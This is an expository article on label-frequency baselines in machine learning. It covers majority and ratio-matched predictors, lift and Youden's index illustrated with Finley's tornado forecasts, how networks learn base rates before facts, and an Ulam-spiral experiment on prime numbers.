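# Label frequency as a shortcut: how models beat chance without learning the structure, and how matched baselines show it

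## What a predictor can score from label frequencies alone

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to each case it receives, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. Researchers often report its quality as accuracy, the share of cases it labels correctly. When one label is much more common than the other, a classifier can be highly accurate without using any information about the individual cases. If 95% of the cases in a data set are negative, a program that always outputs "negative" without reading its input is 95% accurate.

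A trained model may learn only how often each label occurs, either in the whole dataset or within some easily recognised group of cases, and nothing of the structure the task was meant to test. To judge whether this has happened, we need to calculate the score a predictor would get from label frequencies alone.

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of trial tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), a history of the dispute that followed, pools the results into 2,803 forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. Two months after Finley's paper, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Gilbert's arithmetic was right, but Finley's forecasts still contained a good deal of real information, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

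### A confusion table and its scores

A confusion table sorts cases by their true label and the label the classifier gave them. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the following worked example with 1,000 cases.

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly negative | 90 | 810 | 900 |
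| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The base rate, π, is the share of cases that truly carry the positive label, here 10%. The prediction rate, q, is the share to which the classifier gives that label, rightly or wrongly, here 17%. Unlike the base rate, which is a property of the data, the prediction rate is a property of the model. As Powers (2020) stresses in *Evaluation*, the experimenter can change it at will by moving the model's decision threshold.

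Accuracy is (80 + 810)/1,000, or 89%. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, is 80/170, or 47.1%. Recall, the share of actual positives that the classifier finds, is 80/100, or 80%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), or 59.3%. Many researchers prefer F1 to accuracy when positives are rare because its calculation leaves out correctly labelled negatives, of which there are 810 here.

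This classifier finds four out of five positives, but it is less accurate than a program that always outputs "negative", which would be 90% accurate on the same data.

### Four baselines

A baseline is a simple predictor whose score a model ought to beat. We can rank the four baselines that matter here by how much information about the label frequencies each uses.

Uniform guessing uses no information about label frequencies. It gives each label with equal probability, so with two labels its accuracy is 50% whatever the base rate. The majority predictor uses only the identity of the most common label, which it gives to every case. The ratio-matched predictor gives the positive label to a randomly chosen share q of the cases, usually with q set to the positive label's base rate, π. The last baseline uses just enough of the input to sort the cases into groups, then predicts from the base rate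 of each group.

This ranks the predictors by information, but their scores do not always follow the same order. The majority predictor beats the ratio-matched predictor on accuracy, as the next part explains. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) gives a general procedure for setting a baseline. It considers every predictor that picks some share of the cases at random and labels them positive, calculates each one's expected score on the chosen measure, and uses the best score as the baseline. The best predictor for accuracy always gives the majority label. The best for recall and F1 always gives the positive label, which yields an F1 of 2π/(1+π), where π is the share of positive cases.

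The score available from label frequencies alone can be surprisingly high. In a heart disease data set from Cleveland, 139 of 303 patients are ill, and labelling every patient ill gives an F1 of 0.629. Van de Bijl and colleagues trained five standard algorithms on nine tenths of these patients and tested them on the rest. Two of the five, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method, scored below that baseline on F1. The test set had only about 30 patients, so chance may explain part of the shortfall, but a useful diagnostic model should score well above the baseline.

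A sequel, *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023), proves that, for any measure that does not depend on the order of the cases, no predictor that ignores its input can do better on average than the best member of this family. A model that reliably scores higher must therefore be using the input.

A predictor can beat the overall base rate by using very little of the input. Every prime number except 2 is odd, so primes are about twice as common among odd numbers as among all numbers. A predictor that looks only at the last digit and picks odd numbers at random is therefore about twice as precise as one that picks from all numbers at random, though it tests for no divisor other than 2.

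Conditional base rates can also be a legitimate source of a score, depending on what the test is for. *Detection of Topological Materials with Machine Learning* (2019), which predicts a crystal's electronic class from its composition and symmetry, deliberately gives them to the model. For each symmetry group, the researchers calculated the share of training materials in each class. One group contained no crystalline topological insulators (materials that insulate inside and conduct at the surface), while in another they made up 47%. The model did almost as well with these frequencies alone as with the frequencies and the group's number together. Symmetry affects the physics of these materials, so these frequencies are a reasonable basis for predicting their class.

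### The expected scores of random picking

The ratio-matched predictor's scores follow from one assumption, that its picks are independent of the true labels. A share π of the cases is positive and the predictor picks a share q of all cases, so the share that is both positive and picked is πq. The same multiplication fills the rest of the table: (1−π)q for false positives, π(1−q) for missed positives, and (1−π)(1−q) for correctly labelled negatives. The scores are then:

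- accuracy = πq + (1−π)(1−q)
- precision = πq/q = π
- recall = πq/π = q
- F1 = 2πq/(π+q)

When q equals π, precision, recall and F1 all equal the base rate. *MoVa* (2025), a study of how well models classify morals and values, uses this as its random baseline. In one data set, 19.23% of the cases carry the label "liberty", so the baseline F1 for that label is 0.1923. This baseline is lenient, because a program that labelled every case "liberty" would reach an F1 of 0.323. A model with an F1 of 0.30 would beat the random baseline but score lower than that program.

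The table below sets π at 5.27%. *Machine Learnability as a Measure of Order in Aperiodic Sequences* (Dodgson, Joedhitya and colleagues, 2025) used this share of primes for a baseline in its experiment on images of prime numbers.

| Predictor | Prediction rate | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 50% | 50.0% | 5.27% | 50% | 9.5% |
| Majority predictor (always negative) | 0% | 94.7% | undefined | 0% | 0% |
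| Ratio-matched predictor | 5.27% | 90.0% | 5.27% | 5.27% | 5.27% |
| Always positive | 100% | 5.27% | 5.27% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Random picks among odd numbers only | 5.27% | 90.6% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

In 10,000 cases there would be 527 positives, and the ratio-matched predictor would label 527 cases positive, only about 28 of them correctly. The other 499 would be false alarms, and the predictor would miss 499 true positives. Its accuracy would still be 90.0%, because it would correctly label nearly 9,000 cases negative.

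The majority predictor has a higher accuracy, 94.7%, but finds no positives. The expected accuracy of random picking can be rewritten as (1−π) − q(1−2π), so when positives are the minority, predicting them more often lowers accuracy, and a random picker scores highest by never predicting them. With more than two labels, a random picker's expected accuracy is an average of the base rates, weighted by how often it predicts each label, so it cannot exceed the largest base rate, which is the majority predictor's accuracy.

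The formulas also show that under random picking, precision depends only on π and recall only on q, while accuracy and F1 depend on both. Precision also depends on the base rate for real classifiers. Baygin and colleagues hold a classifier's recall at 80% on positives and 90% on negatives, and change only the mix of cases. As the base rate falls from 50% to 0.1%, precision falls from 0.889 to 0.008.

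Recall does not depend on π, which helps when comparing data sets, but a model can raise it by labelling more cases positive. A random picker that labels 5% of cases positive finds 5% of the positives, and one that labels half the cases positive finds half of them. Higher recall on one data set than on another may therefore mean that the model recognises positives better there, or only that it gives the positive label more often.

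### Lift and the recall sum

Lift adjusts for what random picking can score by dividing precision by the base rate, π. A random picker's precision is π, so its lift is 1 at any prediction rate. In the table of 1,000 cases, the classifier's lift is 0.471/0.10, or 4.7, so a case it marks as positive is 4.7 times as likely to be positive as a case drawn at random.

Lift can also be calculated from recall. The share of all cases that are true positives equals both recall × π and precision × q, so precision = recall × π/q, which is one of the identities in Powers. Dividing by π gives lift = recall/q, and 0.80/0.17 is again 4.7. Random picking at the same prediction rate would reach a recall of q, so lift also compares the model's recall with chance. A rise in recall should be checked this way, because making more positive predictions raises expected recall even when the picks are random.

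The recall sum is recall on the positives plus recall on the negatives, minus 1. In the example it is 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.70. Guessing positive at random with probability q gives q + (1−q) − 1, which is 0 for every q. Statisticians call the measure Youden's index, and Powers calls it informedness. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed it in 1884, in reply to Finley.

Peirce's interpretation of the recall sum is still the clearest. Suppose that a share s of the forecasts comes from an infallible method and the rest are marked positive at random at some rate r. Recall on the positives is then s + (1−s)r. The infallible method raises no false alarms, so the share of negatives wrongly marked as positive is (1−s)r. Subtracting this share from the recall on the positives leaves s, which is the recall sum. Murphy reports that Finley's forecasts score 0.523, as if an infallible forecaster had made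 about half of them and a random one the rest.

Finley was less accurate than the majority predictor, but his other figures also show that his forecasts were much more informative. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, a base rate of 1.8%. He forecast them 100 times, a prediction rate of 3.6%, and 28 of those forecasts came true. His precision was therefore 28%, a lift of about 15 over the base rate. A random forecaster with the same prediction rate would have been right 94.7% of the time. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives his improvement on that chance level as 36%, meaning that his accuracy was 36% of the way from 94.7% to 100%.

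The formulas for random picking give averages, and on a small test set a random picker can score well above them by luck. Van de Bijl and colleagues give the full distribution of the number of hits, which is hypergeometric because the picks are drawn without replacement. For Finley, the mean is 1.8 hits and the standard deviation is about 1.3. His 28 hits are some 20 standard deviations above the mean, so luck can't explain them. With 30 cases instead of 2,803, one would have to do this calculation before drawing any conclusion.

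Lift measures how much more likely a model's pick is to be prime than a number chosen at random, while the recall sum also depends on how many picks the model makes. The recall sum equals q(lift − 1)/(1 − π), where q is the fraction of numbers the model marks as prime and π is the fraction that are prime. The predictor that picks at random among odd numbers has a lift of 2 however many numbers it picks, but its recall sum is 0.056 if it marks 5.27% of all numbers as prime and 0.53 if it marks every odd number.

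Lift also has a ceiling, because precision cannot exceed 1. The ceiling is 1/π, which is 2 at a base rate of 50% and 100 at a base rate of 1%. In the example with fixed recalls of 80% and 90%, lift rises from 1.8 to 7.9 as the base rate falls from 50% to 0.1%, while the recall sum stays at 0.70. A comparison of lifts across very different base rates should account for this dependence on the base rate.

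### When the score and the base rate fall together

The base rate often changes with the size of the problem. Primes are rarer among larger numbers, for example, and a model's score at spotting them may drop too. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini et al., 2019) shows the same difficulty in fraud detection, where the fraud rate and the detector's score (the area under the precision-recall curve) both fell over time. It was impossible to tell from the score alone whether the detector had got worse or fraud had just become rarer.

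To isolate the effect, they drew a million artificial cases from two overlapping bell curves and applied the best possible model at every base rate from 50% down to 0.1%. F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve still fell steeply as the base rate dropped. To correct for this, they calculate precision at a fixed reference base rate π₀ by multiplying the number of false positives by π(1−π₀)/(π₀(1−π)). In the table of 1,000 cases, with π₀ at 50%, the 90 false positives become 10 and precision becomes 80/90, or 0.889. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a recent study of language models, applies the same correction to F1.

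Another approach, the decay comparison, plots the unadjusted score beside the base rate across problem sizes to see which falls faster. It is easiest to follow with precision, which is lift multiplied by the base rate. If both curves are rescaled to start at 100, the ratio of the precision curve to the base-rate curve at any later point is the lift at that point divided by the lift at the start. The table gives three invented cases.

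| | Precision at π = 10% | Precision at π = 5% | Precision at π = 1% | End as share of start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random picking (lift 1 throughout) | 10% | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| Pattern that holds at all scales (lift 2 throughout) | 20% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Fading pattern (lift 4, then 3, then 1.5) | 40% | 15% | 1.5% | 3.75% |

The base rate falls to 10% of its starting value. The precision of random picking falls by the same proportion, and so does that of a predictor using a pattern that is equally useful at every scale. Picking among odd numbers is one example. Half of all whole numbers are odd however large they get, so this predictor's precision stays at twice the density of primes. A score that falls in proportion to the base rate therefore doesn't prove that a model learned only frequencies. The rescaling removes the level of the lift, which is the only difference between the first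 two rows.

If precision falls faster than the base rate, lift declines. A random picker's lift cannot decline, so this is evidence that the model used something in the input. It is weaker evidence that the pattern in the data weakens, because lift also equals recall divided by the prediction rate. A model that marks more cases as positive on larger problems will usually be adding picks it is less certain of, which lowers its lift even if the pattern is as strong as before.

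Random picking gives an F1 equal to the base rate π only when the prediction rate q equals π. If a random picker keeps q at 10% while π falls from 10% to 1%, its F1 falls from 10% to 1.8%, a much smaller drop than the base rate's. The right comparison for a model's F1 is therefore 2πq/(π+q), where q is the model's own prediction rate at each size.

*Detection of Topological Materials with Machine Learning* makes a comparison of this kind across crystal types, which differ in how often topological insulators occur. The researchers compared their model's F1 with that of a random classifier that predicts "topological insulator" 14% of the time, matching the overall share of such insulators. The random classifier's F1 accounted for the variation in the model's F1 over the first seven crystal types. On the last three, the model's F1 dropped much more sharply than the random classifier's. Differing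 frequencies could not explain that drop, and the researchers had no clear explanation for it.

### Shortcut learning

Predicting from label frequencies is one case of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term in machine learning, and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network labels new pictures with the same layout correctly but falls to chance when location no longer predicts the label, because it learned location and ignored shape. A shortcut in this sense relies on a cue that predicts the label in the available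 data but isn't the structure the task was meant to test.

One of their real examples shows a classifier using a conditional base rate. It detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions mostly on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

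In a hypothetical example, two hospitals supply 500 scans each, with 150 cases of pneumonia at one and 10 at the other. A program that labels every scan from the first hospital positive finds 150 of the 160 cases without using any information about the lungs. Its lift is 1.9, and its recall sum is 0.52, the same as Finley's. Lift and the recall sum rule out random picking, but they cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution, because a shortcut also uses the input.

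Unlike most shortcuts, the overall base rate involves no feature that a test could remove or scramble. Moving the stars exposes the location rule, but a test set drawn at random from the same source as the training data has nearly the same label frequencies, so the majority predictor scores about as well on it as on the training data. Its accuracy changes only when the mix of labels changes. *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists high-frequency labels among the cues that language models exploit. According to research reviewed in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), neural networks rely on a simple cue even when a more informative one is present, if the informative one is harder to learn.

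## Facts about invented people: why networks learn frequencies first

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, in small steps that reduce a measure of error, the loss. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which for each case is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct label. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Early in training, the easiest way to reduce the loss is usually to match the label frequencies.

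### The best constant prediction

Suppose the network ignores its input and gives every case the same probability p of being positive. With a base rate of π, its average loss is

L(p) = −π ln p − (1−π) ln(1−p)

The slope of this curve is (p−π)/(p(1−p)), which is negative when p is below π and positive when p is above it. The loss is therefore lowest at p = π, so the best constant prediction is the base rate. Its loss is −π ln π − (1−π) ln(1−π), the entropy of the label distribution, which measures how uncertain the label is to someone who knows only the frequencies.

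The result holds for any number of labels. If label i occurs with frequency πᵢ and the network always gives it probability pᵢ, the loss equals the entropy of the frequencies plus the sum of πᵢ ln(πᵢ/pᵢ) over all labels. That sum is never negative, and it is zero only when every pᵢ equals πᵢ.

A network can reach this constant by changing very little. Its last layer adds up weighted features of the input, adds a number called the output bias, and converts the total z into a probability, p = 1/(1+e^(−z)). For a case with label y (1 if positive, 0 if negative), the slope of the loss with respect to the bias is p − y. Averaged over all cases, this slope is the mean prediction minus the base rate π. Each training step therefore lowers the bias while the mean prediction is above π, and the average slope is zero once the two are equal.

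If the base rate is 5% and an untrained network gives every case a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.693 nats and the slope of the loss with respect to the bias is 0.45. When the bias reaches ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.94, the network gives every case a probability of 5% and the loss is 0.199. The loss has fallen by 71% before the network uses any input, so a learning curve that drops steeply and then flattens may show only that the network has learned the base rate.

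At the start of training, the slopes on the input features' weights are smaller than the slope on the bias. For a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the initial slope on its weight has size r√(π(1−π)), where r is the feature's correlation with the label. A feature with a correlation of 0.1 gives a slope of 0.022, about a twentieth of the slope on the bias.

The same derivation applies within any group of cases that the network can recognise. If all the positives lie in one half of the data, much as nearly all primes are odd, the base rates in the two halves are 10% and 0%. Predicting these rates instead of the overall 5% lowers the loss from 0.199 to 0.163.

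The constant's results depend on how the experimenter turns probabilities into labels. Always choosing the likelier label gives the majority predictor, while drawing labels at random with the predicted probability gives the ratio-matched predictor.

### Why the constant usually comes first

The derivation shows that the frequencies are worth learning, but a network might still learn other things at the same time. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether networks learn the frequencies first. Each of the eight items in their task had several labels, some shared by many items and others by few. Both simple linear networks and image-recognition networks began by giving nearly the same output for every item, and that output approached the average of the labels. They learned to tell the items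 apart only later.

Rubruck and colleagues proved that linear networks with bias terms must learn label frequencies first when the data have a certain symmetry. A bias acts like a feature that every case shares, so all the cases contribute to the same adjustment, and that adjustment grows faster than any that separates one case from another. Linear networks without bias terms skipped this early phase of learning the frequencies.

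Image networks without bias terms still went through the early phase of learning label frequencies when they trained on ordinary pictures of handwritten digits. These pictures overlap so much that the overlap acts as a shared feature. When the researchers removed the overlap by putting each kind of digit in its own region of a larger image, the early phase disappeared.

People showed a similar bias. Over three days, volunteers learned which plants grew on which planets, and early on they chose the plants shared by the most planets too often. A second group did the same. The resemblance to the networks is qualitative, and the experiment doesn't show whether the cause is the same.

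### Biographies of invented people

In most real tasks, it is hard to say exactly how well a model could do from frequencies alone. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *How do language models learn facts?* by inventing the facts. They generated a population of people, 64,000 by default, each with a unique name and six randomly chosen attributes, none of which can be worked out from the others. They trained a small, 44-million-parameter language model on short biographies of these people.

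Each biography has one sentence per attribute, in random order. Each attribute has 25 sentence templates, such as "[name] is a native of [city]". For each person, training used 20 of these templates and the test used the other five, so the model could not succeed by memorising sentences. The name and the kind of attribute always come before the value, so a model that had learned every fact could predict every value with certainty.

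The "no knowledge" baseline is the loss of an ideal model that knows how often each value occurs but nothing about any individual. The values are equally likely, so the entropy of each attribute is the logarithm of the number of possible values, and the baseline is the average over the six attributes. The counts that Zucchet and colleagues give lead to these figures:

| Attribute | Possible values | Entropy (nats) |
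|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.68 |
| Current location | 800 | 6.68 |
| Company | 500 | 6.21 |
| University | 200 | 5.30 |
| Major | 100 | 4.61 |
| Birth date | about 75,000 | 11.2 |
| Average (the baseline) | | 6.8 |

A model at this baseline uses part of the input. It has to identify from the sentence which kind of attribute comes next, such as a city or a university, and spread its probability over the right list. It has therefore learned the conditional base rates for each kind of attribute. Its accuracy would be only about 0.3%, because even the easiest attribute offers just a one in 100 chance of guessing right. Frequencies alone can give high accuracy where one label dominates, but here they lower the loss while leaving accuracy close to zero.

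Training went through three phases. In the first, very short phase, the model learned the overall distribution of attribute values, and its loss fell to the baseline. The loss then stayed there for a long stretch with almost no correct answers. In the third phase, the loss dropped below the baseline as the model began to link individuals to their attributes. The pattern held across changes to the learning rate, batch size, number of people and model size, and it also appeared in a recurrent network.

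A simpler version of the task shows the same steps. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), a model learns facts made of a subject, a relation and an answer, with eight possible answers per relation. Its loss starts at the logarithm of the total number of answers, levels off at ln 8, or 2.08 nats, and then falls to zero. On the plateau, the model gives answers that fit the relation but ignores the subject.

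### What holds the model at the baseline

Zucchet and colleagues offer two explanations for the plateau. The optimisation explanation is that the parameters may be near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat in every direction, so each training step makes little progress. The statistical explanation is that one biography of a person gives no evidence that the person's birthplace will be the same in the next, so the model needs several biographies to learn that attributes belong to individuals.

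The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, which the researchers take as support for the statistical explanation. With 64,000 people and 128 biographies per training step, each person appears about once every 500 steps. Doubling the population doubles that interval, so if a model must see each person a fixed number of times, it would need twice as many steps. The evidence is not decisive, because seeing each person less often could also slow the escape from a saddle point.

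A further experiment suggests a bottleneck in the model's attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier words when it predicts the next one. To recall a fact, the model has to carry information from the person's name to the position where it predicts the answer. Until it attends to the name from that position, the error signal from a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words, and little of it reaches the parts of the model that could store the fact.

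To test this, the researchers saved a model's attention patterns at various points in training, then trained a new model from scratch with those patterns in place of its own. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. This suggests that the number of biographies seen in training is not the only obstacle, although the saved patterns themselves came from earlier training on biographies.

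Patterns saved early, at steps 500 and 1,000, were worse than those of an untrained model. By then the model had learned to attend to the words that reveal the kind of attribute, which is all it needs to learn the frequencies, and it paid less attention to the name. Learning the frequencies therefore seems to have delayed learning the facts. During the plateau, attention to the name gradually recovered while the loss stayed flat. The attention measurements are correlational, but the restarts are a direct intervention.

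Other studies also find progress that the loss doesn't show. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on algorithmic tasks. The models often found a partial solution during the plateau, and intervening on their attention changed how long the plateau lasted. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that models on a plateau have finished learning the words of the templates but have only begun to learn the words that identify the subject. A flat loss at the frequency baseline therefore describes the model only at that point in training, and longer training may change it.

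The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, apparently because the model could build its recall mechanism on the frequent people and reuse it for the rest. However, it learned about the rare people more slowly. A schedule that began with a subset and then moved to everyone did better than uniform sampling. With 128,000 people, such a schedule led to 94.9% accuracy, whereas a model trained only on 83,000 of them would have scored 63.3% on the full population.

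### Predictions on unfamiliar inputs

A trained network can also return to predicting label frequencies when its inputs are unlike those it learned from. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions often move towards the best constant prediction as inputs become less like the training data. For a network trained with cross-entropy, this constant prediction is the label distribution of its training data.

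The researchers used eight datasets, including photographs, skin lesions, faces and product reviews, and three loss functions. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred pictures, sketches of objects the network had seen only in photographs, and reviews by new users. To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers trained a second, simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The more easily it could separate them, the closer the network's predictions tended to be to the best constant prediction.

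The researchers' explanation is that an unfamiliar input matches the learned weights poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the biases, which are the same for every input, come to dominate the output. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was indeed close to the best constant. They also analysed a simplified network mathematically and found that its final bias depends only on the training cases nearest the decision boundary. The bias therefore reflects the label frequencies only if those cases have the same mix of labels as the rest.

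The best constant prediction depends on what the network was trained to predict. In one test, a network estimated the reward for each possible answer, with +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten labels, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining. The network abstained more often as its inputs grew noisier, while an ordinary classifier facing the same choice almost never abstained.

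Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. Images of digits altered to fool the network produced stronger internal signals than normal digits, and predictions further from the constant. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, its predictions drifted to the constant if the pictures were blurred, but rose if they contained speckled noise, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles.

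Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that the finding applies to networks with high-dimensional inputs and bounded outputs, whereas a network that predicts an unbounded number from a simple input tends to diverge. One of their networks, trained on the function x² between −3 and 3, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000. A second network, built from units with bounded outputs, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, far from the average of 3 in its training range. A network's output can therefore level off on unfamiliar inputs at a different value from the one the label frequencies would give.

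*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a more specific case, for models pretrained to label the rows of new tables. If a row is so far from the examples that the model's attention no longer distinguishes between them, the model gives it the same prediction as every other such row. The model's accuracy on these rows is then the share that carry the predicted label.

In language models, the relevant frequencies may come from only part of the training data. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For questions within the model's knowledge, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For questions beyond it, half the answers were B and half were C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's predictions came to half B and half C. When it could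 not answer, it fell back on the answer frequencies of the training questions beyond its knowledge, which is a base rate conditional on unfamiliarity.

When Zucchet and colleagues tested the biography model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data, its loss rose above the no-knowledge baseline soon after the plateau ended, rather than returning to it, because the model confidently gave wrong answers. It was still less confident about these people than about those in the training data. The result probably differs from the one with blurred photographs because the new names were new combinations of familiar first, middle and last names, so the input still produced a strong signal.

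### Testing at scales the model never saw

Problems larger than any in the training data are unfamiliar inputs too. Suppose a network trains on numbers of which 10% have positive labels, but only 1% do in a larger range. If the network reverts to its training frequencies, it will give every large number a 10% probability of being positive. Its loss can fall from as much as 0.325 nats on the training range, the entropy at the training base rate, to 0.127 on the larger range, even though it cannot tell the large numbers apart. The best constant prediction for the larger range, 1%, would have a loss of 0.056.

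With a threshold of 50%, the same network never predicts "positive", and its accuracy in the larger range is 99%. If the experimenter instead draws labels at random from the predicted probabilities, the network becomes a random picker, and its precision is the new base rate, 1%. In a decay comparison, it would look like a model that had learned only frequencies. But many of the networks that reverted in Kang and colleagues' experiments were accurate on familiar inputs, so reversion at a new scale doesn't show what a network had learned at the old one.

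A network may also do something other than revert to the label frequencies. Large numbers are written with the same ten digits as small ones, so unlike blurred photographs, they are new combinations of familiar parts. The network may go on using the last digit correctly while the rest of its method fails, or it may assign one label to every number with high probability. Its recall would then be 100% on that label and 0% on the other, so its recall sum, which is the two recalls added together minus 1, would be 0. When a network trained to recognise families of primes is tested on larger numbers, a rise in its recall could therefore come from a change in how often it predicts each label.

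Success at a new scale is more informative. Rocha and colleagues note that a network whose output is made of straight-line pieces can learn the function |x| from a limited range and extend it beyond that range almost without error, because |x| is also made of straight lines. Scores that stay well above every frequency baseline far outside the training range are good evidence that the model has learned a rule that holds there, though the rule may be as simple as "odd numbers only".

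### Label frequencies in a prompt

A language model can also pick up label frequencies without any training, from the solved examples (called demonstrations) that users often put in a prompt before the case they want solved. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight short descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models preferred "dog" to "cat" in at most 12% of the tests. When the prompt had equal numbers of both labels, they did so in 51% to 86%.

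Those percentages cover only dogs, so they measure recall on one label. A program that always answers "cat" would score 0% on this measure and 50% on an even mix of cats and dogs. The models had thus become nearly constant predictors, even though most could do the task with no demonstrations. In one model, Llama 3.2 1B, the middle layers still held the correct answer, but the later layers overrode it.

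The effect depends on the position of the labels as well as their count. In the largest model, accuracy was 42% with seven "cat" labels out of eight and 0% with eight. One correctly labelled dog at the end of the list raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but the same example at the start left it at 0%. The effect also appeared when the demonstrations had different labels. When the labels were a mix of five nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

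Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of permitted answers, and calls this a failure of inference. But the models may be inferring reasonably, because a prompt in which nobody answers "dog" is some evidence that "dog" is not wanted. All six models were also base models, which lack the training that turns a language model into an assistant. In one assistant model, using its normal chat format cut the gap to 18 percentage points.

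Frequencies in the prompt can raise a score as well as lower it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, compared models on 34 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, with five demonstrations each. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the demonstrations. As a control, the researchers repeated the tests using only demonstrations whose answers differed from the correct one. The accuracy of an ordinary model with a billion parameters fell from 20.6% to 15.1%. On three tasks that involve whole sentences, it fell from 39.2% to 4.7%, while on translation, where answers rarely repeat, it stayed at 4.3%.

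The control reversed the ranking of two models, an ordinary one and one called Hapax. Hapax was trained with a loss that left out any word the model could have predicted by copying an earlier passage. It scored slightly below the ordinary model on the standard prompts, at 19.5%, but above it when the correct answer was missing from the demonstrations, at 22.1%.

In a task with two labels, however, removing the correct answer from the prompt leaves five demonstrations that all carry the other label, the arrangement that made Liu's models fail. Part of the ordinary model's drop may therefore come from being misled by these demonstrations, not only from losing a hint. Hapax may have an advantage here because its training made it less likely to repeat words from the prompt. For tasks with few labels, a prompt that shows each label equally often, in varying order, would test both models more fairly.

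## Prime numbers as images: the experiment and its ratio-matched baseline

Prime numbers suit a study of label frequencies because the share of numbers that are prime falls slowly and predictably as the numbers grow. Dodgson and colleagues turned the primes into black-and-white pictures, trained image networks to fill in the hidden parts, and compared the networks' performance on smaller and larger numbers. They also compared the networks with a predictor that uses only the share of primes. They concluded from these comparisons that the networks had learned patterns in the primes, and that those patterns fade as the numbers grow.

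### The Ulam spiral

The pictures are Ulam spirals. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam drew the first one in 1963, during a boring talk. To make one, write 1 in the middle of a grid and wind the following numbers around it. The usual layout, shown on the *Ulam spiral* page of OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, has 2 to the right of 1 and 3 above 2. The first 49 numbers are shown below, beside the same grid with # marking each prime.

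```
37 36 35 34 33 32 31      # . . . . . #
38 17 16 15 14 13 30      . # . . . # .
39 18  5  4  3 12 29      . . # . # . #
40 19  6  1  2 11 28      . # . . # # .
41 20  7  8  9 10 27      # . # . . . .
42 21 22 23 24 25 26      . . . # . . .
43 44 45 46 47 48 49      # . . . # . .
```

In larger spirals the primes visibly gather along certain diagonals. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, quotes Ulam's own description of a "strongly nonrandom appearance".

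Parity explains much of this pattern. Each step along the spiral moves to a neighbouring square and adds 1, so odd and even numbers alternate like the colours of a chessboard. Every prime except 2 is odd, so these primes all lie on squares of one colour. Squares of the same colour meet only at their corners, so they line up diagonally.

Divisibility by larger numbers makes some of these diagonals richer in primes than others. The diagonal 5, 17, 37, 65 follows the formula 4n² + 1, which never gives a multiple of 3, whereas a third of all odd numbers are multiples of 3. The diagonal 9, 25, 49, 81 consists of odd squares, so it contains no primes. According to a 1923 conjecture by Hardy and Littlewood, numbers of the form 4n² − 2n + 41, which also lie on a diagonal, are almost seven times as likely to be prime as random numbers of similar size. A network given images of the spiral could therefore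 learn the simple chessboard pattern or subtler regularities, such as which diagonals are rich in primes.

### Why primes thin out

Larger numbers have more possible divisors, so primes become rarer as numbers grow. The prime number theorem, which Jacques Hadamard and Charles Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved independently in 1896, gives the rate. According to the PrimePages reference page *prime number theorem*, the chance that a random number n is prime is about 1/ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm, so the average gap between primes near n is about ln n.

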